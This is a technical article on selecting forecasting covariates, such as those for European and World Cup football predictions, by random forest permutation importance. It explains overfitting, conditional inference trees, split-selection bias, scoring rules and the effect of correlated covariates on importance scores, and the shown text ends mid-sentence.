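# Choosing forecasting covariates by random forest importance, and the bias from choosing them on the evaluation data

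## Forecasting from few past events with many covariates

Covariate selection means choosing which measured quantities, or covariates, a statistical forecasting model may use. In football, these might include a team's world ranking or the wealth of its country. Much of the literature calls them "features" or "variables". One common way to choose is to fit a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, then rank the covariates by how much the forest's accuracy depends on each, and keep the highest-ranked ones. People use this method most often when the event is rare and there are many candidate covariates, which is also when its results are hardest to check.

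The men's European football championship, for example, normally takes place every four years. To forecast the 2024 tournament, Groll, Hvattum and colleagues had 195 matches from five earlier tournaments and a list of 21 covariates, which they cut to eight (*Modeling and Prediction of the UEFA EURO 2024*, 2024). Random forests are still used for such forecasts. *Machine learning gives the U.S. a 1% chance of winning* (Zeileis, 2026) describes one that Zeileis and his co-workers trained for the 2026 World Cup.

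Repeated covariate values limit how much information the 195 matches provide. Each match supplies two rows, one per team, with the team's goals as the outcome and the differences between the two teams as the covariates. That makes 390 rows, but the second row of each pair repeats the covariates of the first with the signs reversed. The forecasters also record each team's covariates only once per tournament, shortly before it starts, so a team that plays six matches has the same values in all six. With 16 teams in each of the first three tournaments and 24 in each of the next two, the data set contains only 96 distinct team records.

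A forecaster cannot run more tournaments to test a forecast, and the result of the next one is only weak evidence of the forecast's quality. In the University of Innsbruck's *2026 World Cup*, an announcement of the 2026 forecast, Groll points out that the top favourite usually has no more than a 20 percent chance of the title, so another team wins about four times in five even when the forecast is right. Forecasters therefore have to use the same few past matches both to choose covariates and to estimate how well the resulting forecast will do.

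### Overfitting

A model overfits when it reproduces accidents of the data used to fit it along with whatever real pattern those data contain. Suppose a forecaster has three past matches and wants to predict a team's goals from two covariates: *a*, how many decades older its coach is than the opposing coach, and *b*, how many more letters its country's name has. In the first match both differences were zero and the team scored once. In the second the coach was a decade older and the team scored three. In the third the name was one letter longer and the team scored none. The formula

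$$\text{goals} = 1 + 2a - b$$

reproduces all three results exactly. For a team whose coach is two decades older and whose country's name is three letters shorter, it gives 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 goals. The plain average of the three past matches, 1.3 goals, is a far more sensible forecast.

The perfect fit was uninformative, because three adjustable numbers can match any three results. More generally, Strobl, Malley and Tutz (2009) note in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning* that a parametric model with as many parameters as observations explains all the variation in the data at hand (R² = 1) but performs poorly on future samples. Fitting 21 covariates to 195 matches causes the same problem to a lesser degree. A rule of thumb in regression allows one covariate for every ten observations, or about 19 here.

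A noise covariate, such as the length of a country's name, has no real relation to the outcome. Each one gives the fitting procedure another chance to find a coincidental match with the goals scored, so selection can help by removing it. But the forecaster doesn't know which covariates are noise, and dropping a weak but real one loses information. Some methods also discount useless covariates automatically. For example, the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero, sets some of them to exactly zero.

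### From one tree to a forest

A regression tree sorts observations into groups and predicts the group's average outcome for every member. To build one, the algorithm tries each covariate and each possible cut-point, divides the observations in two there, and adds up the squared distances between the outcomes and the average of their own half. It keeps the division with the smallest total, then repeats the search inside each half. Take four teams that scored 0, 1, 2 and 3 goals, listed from the weakest world ranking to the strongest. Around their common average of 1.5 the squared distances sum to 5. A cut in the middle leaves averages of 0.5 and 2.5 and a sum of 1, while a cut after the first team leaves a sum of 2, so the middle cut wins. (Conditional inference trees, the variety in the football forecasts, use a statistical test to pick the covariate. The tree that results has the same form.)

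Strobl and colleagues use artificial data on 200 adolescents to illustrate a full tree that predicts who intends to smoke within the next year. The first split separates the 89 adolescents with no smokers among their four best friends, of whom about 17 percent intend to smoke. The second split divides the other 111 by how often they drank alcohol in the past month. Of the 35 who drank at most once, 34 percent intend to smoke, compared with 79 percent of the 76 who drank more often. These three percentages are the tree's predictions. *Prediction of the FIFA World Cup 2018*, by Groll, Ley and colleagues (2018), shows a similar tree for goals at four World Cups, which splits once on world ranking and once on bookmakers' odds.

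The splitting can continue past three groups until every group contains only identical outcomes, and the tree is then as overfitted as the formula for coaches and letters. Single trees are also unstable. When Strobl and colleagues regrew their tree on four random resamples of the smoking data, all four trees split on friends' smoking, but one used nothing else and another also split once on age and twice on drinking.

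A random forest turns this instability to use. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw a random sample from the data, with replacement, of the same size as the data. Some observations come up several times and about a third do not come up at all.
2. Grow a large tree on that sample. At every split, draw a few covariates at random and search for the best division among those only. The number drawn is called mtry.
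3. Repeat the first two steps many times, with a fresh sample for each tree. The football forecasters mention 5,000 trees as an example.
4. To predict a new case, run its covariates down every tree and average the results.

Averaging helps to the extent that the trees make different errors. If each of *T* trees has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{T}\,\sigma^2 .$$

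With thousands of trees, the second term nearly disappears, but the first does not change. The random draws in steps 1 and 2 are meant to lower ρ. Without the draw of covariates, nearly every tree would split first on the same dominant covariate, and the trees would make similar errors.

Selection could help a random forest by removing noise covariates, provided the informative ones survive. The forest considers only a random draw of covariates at each split, and some draws contain only noise. A common rule sets the size of the draw, mtry, to the square root of the number of covariates, rounded down, which gives 4 for 21 covariates and 2 for eight. If only three of the 21 covariates are informative, 51 percent of draws contain none of them, and any split on those draws can only fit noise. If the forecaster cuts the list to eight and keeps all three, the share falls to 36 percent.

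Breiman's main comparison shows the benefit of averaging, since the forest made fewer errors than its individual trees on all 19 data sets. On a set of 208 sonar signals with 60 covariates, close in size to the football data, the error rate was 15.9 percent for the forest and 31.7 percent for a single tree. This somewhat overstates the forest's advantage, because the single trees came from the forest itself and had not been pruned for use alone. Breiman also proved that the error settles to a limit as the number of trees grows, so adding trees does not cause overfitting. The theorem covers only the number of trees, so it does not protect against a poor choice of covariates, and Strobl and colleagues mention evidence that other settings of a forest can lead to overfitting.

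The observations left out of a tree's sample in step 1 are that tree's out-of-bag data. They played no part in growing the tree, so they can be used to test it. An out-of-bag prediction for an observation averages only the trees whose samples missed it. In the smoking example, with trees grown on resamples but without the random draw of covariates, accuracy was 78 percent when every tree predicted every adolescent and 76.5 percent out of bag. Permutation importance, the score that ranks the covariates, is usually computed on out-of-bag data too. In football these data are slightly less independent of the tree's training data than they seem, because a resample of rows can include one team's row of a match and miss the opponent's.

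### Test data and cross-validation

A model's accuracy on the data used to fit it is a poor guide to its accuracy on new cases, as the three-match formula showed. The simplest remedy is to split the data, fit the model to one part (the training data) and measure its error on the other (the test data). Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, gives 70 percent as the usual share for training. With 195 matches, that would leave about 58 for testing, and a success rate near one half would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The model would also be fitted to nearly a third fewer matches.

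Louppe recommends *k*-fold cross-validation for small samples. The forecaster divides the data into *k* parts called folds, often ten. Each fold is used once to test a model fitted to all the others, and the average error over the folds estimates the error on new data. This uses every match for testing while still training each model on most of the data.

The football forecasters make each tournament a fold, so a model fitted to four championships predicts the fifth. This suits the data better than random folds would, because a team's covariates barely change between matches in a tournament except through the opponent, and random folds would put the same team's record in both the training and test data.

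### Scoring the predictions

The forest predicts an expected number of goals for each team. The forecasters use each prediction as the mean of a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, and calculate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss from the two distributions. For the opening match of the 2026 World Cup, Zeileis reports 1.9 expected goals for Mexico and 0.7 for South Africa, which give a 65 percent chance of a Mexican win, 21 percent of a draw and 14 percent of a South African win.

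The classification rate is the share of matches in which the outcome with the highest forecast probability occurred. It is easy to read but ignores how high that probability was. If the most likely outcome occurs, it counts the same whether its probability was 40 percent or 90 percent. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), on forecasts for the Italian league, reports the rate only for comparison with earlier work. The rate is also coarse, since one match in 195 changes it by half a percentage point.

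The ranked probability score (RPS) uses the whole forecast and takes account of the order of the outcomes, with a draw lying between a win and a loss. For three outcomes with forecast probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$, and with $e_j$ equal to 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others,

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[(p_1 - e_1)^2 + (p_1 + p_2 - e_1 - e_2)^2\right].$$

Suppose a forecast gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to win, draw and loss. Its running totals are 0.5 after win and 0.8 after draw. If the team wins, the result's running totals are 1 and 1, so the gaps are 0.5 and 0.2 and the score is half the sum of their squares, (0.25 + 0.04)/2 = 0.145. If the team loses, the result's totals are 0 and 0 and the score is (0.25 + 0.64)/2 = 0.445. Lower scores are better. The score ranges from 0, when the forecast gave the actual outcome a probability of 1, to 1, when it gave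 a win a probability of 1 and the team lost, or the reverse.

Because the outcomes are ordered, the RPS also depends on how far the remaining probability lies from the actual outcome. If the forecast had been 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the win would have scored 0.17 instead of 0.145, because more probability lay on the outcome furthest from a win. The RPS is also strictly proper, as *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) explains, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities.

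Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, disputes that a score should take account of the order of the outcomes. In simulations, the ignorance score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, identified the perfect forecasts from fewer matches than the RPS did. This is a serious objection to the RPS where matches are scarce, but the RPS remains the customary score in football and the tournament forecasters use it.

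Forecasting methods differ little on this scale. On 250 World Cup matches, Groll and colleagues found that all their methods and the bookmakers had average scores between 0.187 and 0.198. A bias of a few thousandths could therefore reverse the order of two methods.

Suppose a forecaster ranks 21 covariates on 195 matches, keeps eight, and then cross-validates the shorter model on the same matches. The ranking may not separate informative covariates from noise, and the accuracy estimate may be unreliable because the forecaster used the same matches to choose the covariates.

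## How a conditional inference forest scores its covariates

The football forecasters use a forest of conditional inference trees, called a conditional inference forest. Its ranking of the covariates depends on how the trees choose covariates for their splits and how the software computes scores from the finished trees. Either step can raise a covariate's score for reasons unrelated to football.

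### Split-selection bias

The exhaustive search of a classical regression tree favours covariates with many possible divisions, because each division is another chance to match the outcomes by accident. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) compare a two-category covariate, which a tree can divide in only one way, with a four-category covariate, which it can divide in seven. A covariate with 20 unordered categories has 524,287 possible divisions. If each division of a noise covariate had an independent 5 percent chance of appearing to match the outcomes, the chance that at least one of seven did so would be 30 percent. Real divisions of the same covariate overlap, so the true chance is between 5 and 30 percent.

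Numerical covariates differ in the same way. If a covariate records whether a team is the host, the difference between two teams can only be 1, 0 or −1, which leaves two cut-points. A difference in national wealth can take hundreds of values in 390 rows. Even if neither covariate were related to goals, an exhaustive search would choose wealth far more often, a tendency called split-selection bias.

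The bias carries over to importance scores. When many trees split on a covariate near the top, that covariate affects the predictions for many observations, so shuffling its values can greatly raise or lower the forest's accuracy.

### Testing before splitting

Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis (2004), in *Unbiased recursive partitioning*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2006, name overfitting and selection bias as the two fundamental problems of exhaustive search. Pruning a tree after growing it deals with the overfitting but leaves the bias in place. Their remedy is to choose the covariate before looking at any cut-points. For each group of observations, the algorithm works as follows:

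1. Test each candidate covariate for association with the outcome. The result is a p-value, the probability of an association at least this strong if the two were unrelated.
2. Stop if no p-value is small enough. Otherwise take the covariate with the smallest one.
3. Search for the best cut-point in that covariate only.
4. Repeat the procedure in each of the two new groups.

A large number of cut-points no longer helps a covariate to win, because the search for a cut-point begins after the choice of covariate.

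The tests are permutation tests. In the earlier example, four teams scored 0, 1, 2 and 3 goals, listed from the weakest world ranking to the strongest. The test keeps the rankings fixed and assigns the four goal totals in every possible order. Of the 24 orders, only the observed one and its reverse line up goals and ranking perfectly, so the p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. A conditional inference tree with the usual 5 percent threshold would therefore not split this group, which the exhaustive search split in the middle.

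Listing all the orders soon becomes impractical, so the software uses formulas for the mean and variance of the test statistic over all of them. For a numerical covariate *x* and outcome *y* in a group of *n* observations, the basic statistic is the sum of the products $x_i y_i$. Subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives a number whose size is

$$|c| = \sqrt{n-1}\;|r|,$$

where *r* is the ordinary correlation between *x* and *y*. For the four teams *r* is 1 and *c* is about 1.73. A covariate with several unordered categories needs a separate sum for each category, which makes its statistic incomparable with that of a numerical covariate. Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis, in *party*, their guide to the software, therefore compare covariates by p-value, which has the same meaning for every type.

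If goals rose with a covariate up to a point and then fell, the correlation could be near zero and the test could miss the covariate. This is probably a minor problem in football, where most candidate covariates should affect goals in only one direction. In general, though, the choice of statistic matters. *The power of unbiased recursive partitioning* compares this algorithm with two others that also correct for the number of possible splits, and reports that the goodness-of-fit measure is crucial for detecting real effects.

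For a single tree, the stopping rule also adjusts for the number of covariates tested. With 21 candidates, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0024 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The recommended settings for forests use unadjusted p-values instead.

Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, explain that a suitably adjusted test limits the chance of a false split within one group of observations when no covariate is related to the outcome there. This guarantee does not extend to a whole tree, a forest or a ranking of covariates. Milletich and colleagues also fitted other prediction models to the top-ranked covariates from various methods. Conditional inference forests came fourth of 17 methods on 22 classification data sets and third of 18 on eight regression data sets. These results are good evidence for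 the trees but weaker evidence for permutation importance, because the forests scored each covariate by how much its splits reduced the spread of the outcomes.

### Sampling without replacement

Unbiased trees alone do not make importance scores comparable. In 2007, Strobl and colleagues simulated data sets of 120 observations with a two-valued outcome and five covariates, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. They grew forests with two R functions: randomForest, which follows Breiman's original method, and cforest, which grows conditional inference trees. They ran each function on samples drawn with replacement and on subsamples drawn without replacement. The subsamples contained 63.2 percent of the data, about the share of distinct observations in a sample drawn with replacement.

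In the first simulation all five covariates were noise. Over 1,000 data sets, each covariate's permutation importance averaged close to zero, as it should. But with randomForest, the scores of covariates with many categories varied much more between data sets, as they did to a lesser degree with cforest when it sampled with replacement. The spread was roughly equal across covariates only when cforest sampled without replacement. This matters because a forecaster has only one data set, in which one noise covariate can be far more likely than another to get an extreme score even if their average scores are equal.

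In the second simulation, the two-category covariate was informative. The probability of the outcome was 0.5 − *d* in one category and 0.5 + *d* in the other. The table gives the share of data sets in which this covariate received the highest unscaled importance.

| Function | Sampling | *d* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.10 | *d* = 0.15 | *d* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| randomForest | with replacement | 19% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
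| randomForest | without replacement | 19% | 40% | 71% | 92% |
| cforest | with replacement | 32% | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| cforest | without replacement | 37% | 73% | 94% | 99% |

For the weakest effect, randomForest did no better than a random pick among the five covariates, which would be right 20 percent of the time. Most of the improvement comes from cforest's tests. Sampling without replacement adds at most eight percentage points, and only for cforest. Even with only five covariates to rank, the best combination missed the weakest effect in 63 percent of data sets.

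Sampling with replacement duplicates observations, and a test counts each duplicate as new evidence. Even when two variables are unrelated, a sample shows a slight association by chance, and resampling adds about as much again. In large samples this roughly doubles the statistic of a chi-squared test, the standard test of association between two categorical variables. For a two-valued outcome, a test at the 5 percent level then finds a false association in about 17 percent of resamples if the noise covariate has two categories, and in about 72 percent if it has 20. Collecting more data does not help, because the resample grows with the sample. Strobl and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated p-values and report that it disappears without replacement.

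These results apply when the covariates are of different types, and Strobl and colleagues state that a data set with only continuous covariates is not affected. Football covariates are mostly numerical differences between two teams, so the bias should be milder there than in the simulation, although a wealth difference still has many more possible cut-points than a host indicator.

### Permutation importance

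Permutation importance is the rise in prediction error when the software shuffles one covariate's values. Breiman proposed it along with the random forest. For a numerical outcome such as goals, Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, write it as an average over the *T* trees:

$$\widehat{I}(X_j)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}\bigl(y_i-\hat f_t(x_i^{\pi_j})\bigr)^2-\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}\bigl(y_i-\hat f_t(x_i)\bigr)^2\right].$$

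Here $B_t$ is the set of out-of-bag observations for tree *t*, $\hat f_t$ is that tree's prediction, and $x_i^{\pi_j}$ is observation *i* with its shuffled value of covariate *j*. The left-hand term in the brackets is the tree's mean squared error after shuffling, and the right-hand term is its error before. For a categorical outcome, the usual version is the share of correct predictions before shuffling minus the share after.

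Suppose a forest has two trees. Tree 1 splits once, on world ranking, and predicts 2 goals for a team ranked above its opponent and 0 for a team ranked below. It has four out-of-bag observations, and the shuffle happens to swap the rankings of teams A and C.

| Team | Ranking | Goals | Prediction | Squared error | Shuffled ranking | New prediction | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
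| A | above | 3 | 2 | 1 | below | 0 | 9 |
| B | above | 2 | 2 | 0 | above | 2 | 0 |
| C | below | 0 | 0 | 0 | above | 2 | 4 |
| D | below | 1 | 0 | 1 | below | 0 | 1 |

The mean squared error rises from 0.5 to 3.5, so ranking's score in tree 1 is 3. Tree 2 splits only on the length of the country's name, so shuffling the rankings cannot change its predictions, and ranking's score in that tree is 0. The forest's score for ranking is the average of the two, (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5.

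Tree 1 never uses name length, so its score for that covariate is 0. Tree 2 predicts 2 goals for the team with the longer name and 1 for the team with the shorter. Of its four out-of-bag teams, the two with longer names scored 1 and 2 goals, and the two with shorter names scored 2 and 1. Two of the predictions are off by one goal, so the mean squared error is 0.5. If the shuffle swaps the name lengths of only the two mispredicted teams, all four predictions become correct and the error falls to 0. Tree 2's score is then −0.5, and the forest's score for name length is (0 − 0.5)/2 = −0.25.

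A covariate scores zero in any tree that doesn't use it, so its overall score depends on how many trees use it as well as on how much it matters in those trees. The number of trees that use it depends on the forest's settings, including mtry. The score here is in squared goals. *ShadowVIMP* (Müller, Hornung and colleagues, 2026) points out that the size of the score depends on the scale of the outcome, so there is no general value above which a covariate counts as important.

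### What the score estimates

Suppose the covariates contribute separately to the outcome, in what statisticians call an additive model:

$$Y=f_1(X_1)+\dots+f_p(X_p)+\varepsilon,$$

where ε is random noise. Suppose also that the predictions come from the true functions. Before shuffling, the prediction error is ε. Shuffling replaces $X_j$ with an unrelated value $X_j'$ from the same distribution, and the error becomes $\varepsilon+f_j(X_j)-f_j(X_j')$. The two contributions are independent and have the same variance, so their difference adds twice that variance to the mean squared error. This is the result of Gregorutti and colleagues:

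$$I(X_j)=2\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f_j(X_j)\bigr).$$

The factor of two arises because shuffling gives each team a wrong value. Replacing the covariate's contribution with its average would raise the error by only the variance itself.

If a ranking advantage has variance 1 and each unit of it adds half a goal, its score is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. A covariate with the same variance and half the effect scores 0.125, a quarter as much, so the bars in an importance plot exaggerate differences in effect.

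The formula describes an ideal forest that has learned the true functions. In *Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models*, Ramosaj and Pauly (2019) connect the formula to the score that software computes. They prove that a noise covariate's score averages exactly zero at any sample size, and that an informative covariate's average score approaches its ideal value as the sample grows. The proof requires independent covariates, sampling without replacement, a forest whose predictions converge to the truth, and shuffles that give every observation another observation's value. It does not require an additive model.

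Ordinary software does not enforce the condition on shuffles, and teams B and D in the example kept their own rankings. A random shuffle leaves one observation in place on average, regardless of the number of observations. With 390 rows and 63.2 percent of them in each subsample, about 144 rows are out of bag, so the loss is below 1 percent of the score. The lack of independence is a more serious problem, since rankings, wealth and similar covariates tend to rise and fall together.

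The zero in the proof is an average over many hypothetical data sets, and noise can dominate in a single small one. Ramosaj and Pauly note that the power to tell informative covariates from noise depends on the sample size, the number of trees and the signal-to-noise ratio. Goals are very noisy. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so even a perfect forecast of 1.9 expected goals leaves a mean squared error of 1.9. A covariate that shifts expected goals by a standard deviation of 0.2 has an ideal score of only 0.08.

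Software packages also compute different scores under the same name. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found three versions in wide use. They differ in whether they measure the error of each tree or of the whole forest, and in whether they use out-of-bag data or a separate test set. Bénard and colleagues proved that the three versions approach different values as the sample grows, so they can rank the same covariates differently. For independent covariates, they cite an earlier result linking the score to the variance a model can no longer explain without the covariate, which is a sensible quantity for choosing a short list that predicts well.

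### Negative scores and scaled scores

The score of −0.25 for name length means that the wrong values happened to predict those out-of-bag results better than the right ones, not that knowing the length makes forecasts worse in general. Müller and colleagues treat a score near or below zero as a sign that the covariate is comparable to noise. However, noise covariates also get positive scores by luck, so keeping every covariate with a positive score would keep many of them. The forecaster cannot estimate the size of these positive scores from the negative ones, because noise covariates' scores are not distributed symmetrically around zero.

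Many programs also offer a scaled score, or z-score, which divides the average over trees by its standard error. *Approximate False Positive Rate Control in Selection Frequency for Random Forest* (2014) points out that this score grows with the square root of the number of trees. In the example, the two trees' scores of 3 and 0 have a mean of 1.5 and a standard error of 1.5, so the scaled score is 1. With 20 trees, half scoring 3 and half scoring 0, the mean is still 1.5 but the scaled score is 4.4. The forecaster can therefore make a covariate look more significant by growing more trees, without adding any matches to the data.

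In the simulations by Strobl and colleagues, scaling helped randomForest somewhat but made almost no difference for cforest. At *d* = 0.10, with replacement, it raised randomForest's share of correct identifications from 41 to 50 percent, because it partly evened out the differences in spread. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* reports that scaled scores were clearly biased even when no covariate was related to the outcome, while raw scores were unbiased in that case. On this evidence, the raw score is the better choice for a conditional inference forest. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) uses only the raw score, for similar reasons.

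### Shuffling the training data

Computing the score on the observations that the trees were grown on can make an irrelevant covariate look important. The three-match formula, goals = 1 + 2*a* − *b*, reproduced all three results exactly, so its error before shuffling is zero. Exchanging the name-length differences *b* of the second and third matches changes the predictions to 1, 2 and 1 goals, against actual results of 1, 3 and 0. The mean squared error rises to 0.67, which makes the length of a country's name look important. When the fit is perfect, shuffling can never lower the error, so any chance pattern that the model has fitted using a covariate can only raise that covariate's score.

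*A Generalized Variable Importance Metric and Estimator for Black Box Machine Learning* (2022) demonstrates this in a simulation with 100 observations, two informative covariates and a growing number of noise covariates. When the model overfitted, importance scores computed on the training data were biased, especially for the noise covariates. The simulation's alternative was to fit the model on two thirds of the data and compute the scores on the rest. Computing them on out-of-bag data serves the same purpose without holding out a third of the sample.

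Out-of-bag scoring protects each tree's score from that tree's own overfitting. But with many trees, every match is out of bag for some of them, so every match contributes to the overall ranking.

Impurity importance is an older alternative that always has the problem of in-sample scoring, because it credits each covariate with the reduction in the spread of the outcomes that its splits achieve in the training data. In the example of the four teams, the middle cut lowers the sum of squared distances from 5 to 1, so the credit for world ranking is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. No split can increase the sum, so the credit is never negative and it accumulates as a tree grows deeper. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, show that if every covariate is noise and the tree grows until each group holds identical outcomes, the covariates' credits add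 up to the entire variance of the outcome. Impurity importance is also affected by split-selection bias, and it was the most strongly biased of the measures that Strobl and colleagues tried in their simulations. Li and colleagues reduce the problem by computing the credit on out-of-bag data, and Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, offer another correction that is almost as fast to compute as the original measure.

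### Two meanings of "conditional"

The word "conditional" means different things in "conditional inference forest" and "conditional importance". In the first, it describes the permutation tests that choose the splits. Their p-values are conditional on the observed covariate values and outcomes, because the tests vary only how these are matched. In the second, it describes how a covariate's values are shuffled after the trees are finished. Conditional importance shuffles them only among observations that are similar in the correlated covariates, whereas marginal importance shuffles them across all observations.

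The varimp function in the R package party computes either marginal or conditional importance for a forest built with the package's cforest function. *A Laboratory for Recursive Partytioning* (Hothorn, Hornik and colleagues, 2026), the manual for version 1.3-20, lists `conditional = FALSE` as the default, so varimp returns marginal importance unless the user requests conditional importance. It uses out-of-bag data by default, and the manual advises against using the training data. Since version 1.0-0 the default calculation has differed slightly from the formula above. Where a tree splits on the covariate, varimp now shuffles which observations go left and right, without changing the covariate's values. This saves memory and handles missing values, and according to the manual the results agree with the older method apart from random variation.

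By default, cforest draws subsamples without replacement, following the 2007 recommendations. It also fixes mtry at 5 regardless of the number of covariates. According to the manual, this value was chosen for purely technical reasons, and users should set it themselves. If a forecaster keeps the default while cutting the list from 21 covariates to eight, each split chooses from five of eight covariates instead of five of 21. The cut then changes how the forest works as well as which covariates it can use.

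By default, varimp also shuffles each covariate only once per tree, and a forest has 500 trees. Hothorn and colleagues tell users to check that a different random seed gives the same ranking before interpreting it, and to grow more trees if it doesn't. That check shows whether the ranking is stable for the data at hand, not whether another set of tournaments would give the same ranking.

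## Importance when covariates are correlated

Shuffling a covariate across all observations breaks its links with both the outcome and the other covariates. Shuffling world rankings, for example, may give a team of excellent players the ranking of a very weak team. The forest's error then rises partly because ranking matters and partly because the new combination is unrealistic. Marginal importance, the score from this kind of shuffle, can therefore be high for a covariate that adds no predictive information beyond the others.

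### Two hypotheses in one shuffle

In 2008, Strobl and colleagues explained the problem by treating the shuffle as a permutation test. The hypothesis behind such a test is the one under which shuffling makes no difference to the joint distribution of the data. For a covariate $X_j$, an outcome $Y$ and the set $Z$ of all other covariates, that hypothesis is

$$X_j \perp (Y, Z),$$

where ⊥ means "is independent of". A relation with either $Y$ or $Z$ violates it. Forecasters usually care about a different hypothesis,

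$$X_j \perp Y \mid Z,$$

under which $X_j$ gives no information about the outcome to someone who already knows the other covariates.

In an example from surgery, hospitals with more complications also have higher mortality, but the association disappears among patients with similarly severe illness. Hospitals that treat many serious cases have more of both, which can make it seem plausible that the complications cause the deaths.

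In a hypothetical set of ten hospitals, five treat severe cases and have a mortality of 4 percent, and five treat mild cases and have a mortality of 2 percent. The complication rate is high in four of the hospitals with severe cases and one of those with mild cases. A tree might split first on complications because severity was not among the covariates randomly drawn for that split. It predicts 3.6 percent for the five hospitals with a high complication rate, which is their average mortality. It then splits the other five on severity and correctly predicts 4 or 2 percent for each. If the out-of-bag hospitals follow the same pattern, the mean squared error is (4 × 0.4² + 1.6²)/10 = 0.32. When the complication rate is shuffled across all ten, each hospital has an even chance of getting a high rate and therefore a prediction of 3.6 percent, and the error rises to 0.68 on average. The importance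 of the complication rate is this increase of 0.36, although the rate adds no information about mortality once severity is known.

### Shuffling within cells

Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional importance as the remedy. The trees already divide the data by the correlated covariates, so the method reuses their cut-points to find observations that are alike:

1. Choose the covariates to condition on, for example all those whose correlation with $X_j$ exceeds some threshold.
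2. In each tree, collect every cut-point in those covariates.
3. Extend each cut across the whole data set, including branches where the tree did not make it. The cuts form a grid of cells.
4. Shuffle $X_j$ among the out-of-bag observations within each cell, and record the rise in the tree's prediction error.
5. Average the rises over all trees.

In the hospital tree, the cut on severity applies only to hospitals with few complications. Step 3 extends it to all ten hospitals, which gives one cell of severe hospitals and one of mild ones. Shuffling the complication rates within each cell still leaves four high rates in the severe cell and one in the mild cell. The error stays at 0.32, so complications get an importance score of zero.

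The correction depends on which cut-points a tree happens to contain. If a tree splits on complications but never on severity, it has no grid within which to shuffle complications, so they keep their full marginal score in that tree. If the grid is too fine, many cells hold a single observation and there is nothing to shuffle, so even an informative covariate scores near zero.

### A simulation with known coefficients

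Strobl and colleagues compared the two scores on artificial data, where the outcome was a weighted sum of twelve covariates plus a little noise. The first four covariates correlated at 0.9 with each other, and the other eight were independent. Covariates $x_5$ to $x_8$ had the same coefficients as $x_1$ to $x_4$ except for the sign, so a score that reflected only the size of the coefficients would be the same for both sets. The last two columns of the table describe each covariate when it is the only one in a regression.

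| Covariates | Correlated group | Coefficient | Coefficient when used alone | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | yes | 5 | 11.3 | 0.82 |
| $x_3$ | yes | 2 | 11.0 | 0.80 |
| $x_4$ | yes | 0 | 10.8 | 0.78 |
| $x_5$, $x_6$ | no | −5 | −5 | −0.36 |
| $x_7$ | no | −2 | −2 | −0.15 |
| $x_8$ to $x_{12}$ | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Although $x_4$ has no effect of its own, its correlation with the outcome is more than twice as strong as that of $x_5$. Its covariance with the outcome is 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, and the outcome's standard deviation is about 13.8, so the correlation is 0.78. A tree evaluates each covariate separately at its first split, so $x_4$ is almost as good a candidate as $x_1$. Later splits depend on earlier ones in the same branch, but many branches split on $x_4$ before using $x_1$ or $x_2$.

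Over 500 simulated data sets, marginal importance greatly overrated the correlated covariates. The effect was strongest when mtry was small, because $x_4$ was then often considered for a split without any of the covariates correlated with it. Conditional importance, with a correlation threshold of 0.2 in step 1, removed most of the distortion. It gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ almost the same score as $x_5$ and $x_6$, and it lowered the scores of $x_3$ and $x_4$, though they remained above those of $x_7$ and $x_8$.

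Strobl and colleagues also applied both scores to 310 amino acid sequences, some of which bind to a certain molecule. The 104 covariates were 13 chemical properties at each of eight positions. The top few covariates stood out under either score, but the order changed just below them:

| Covariate | Marginal rank | Conditional rank |
|---|---|---|
| h2y8 | 8 | 9 |
| flex8 | 9 | 8 |
| pol3 | 11 | 7 |

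h2y8 and flex8 correlate with influential covariates, whereas pol3 correlates only with uninfluential ones. A forecaster who kept the top ten covariates would drop pol3 under marginal importance and keep it under conditional importance. Nobody knows the true coefficients in these data, so the example shows that the choice of score affects the selection, but it doesn't show that the conditional ranking is correct.

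### When a stand-in is useful

Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, including Strobl, questioned whether high scores for correlated covariates are an error. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010), they reran the twelve-covariate design on 500 data sets of 2,000 observations each.

When they set all the coefficients to zero, the correlated covariates scored only about 0.014 higher than the others with randomForest, and the difference was smaller with cforest. So correlation among the covariates is not enough to produce a high marginal score. Shuffling a covariate affects the predictions only through the splits on that covariate, and those splits add little accuracy unless the correlated group is related to the outcome. The argument from the two hypotheses is therefore limited, because it concerns the distribution of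 the data and not what the forest has learned.

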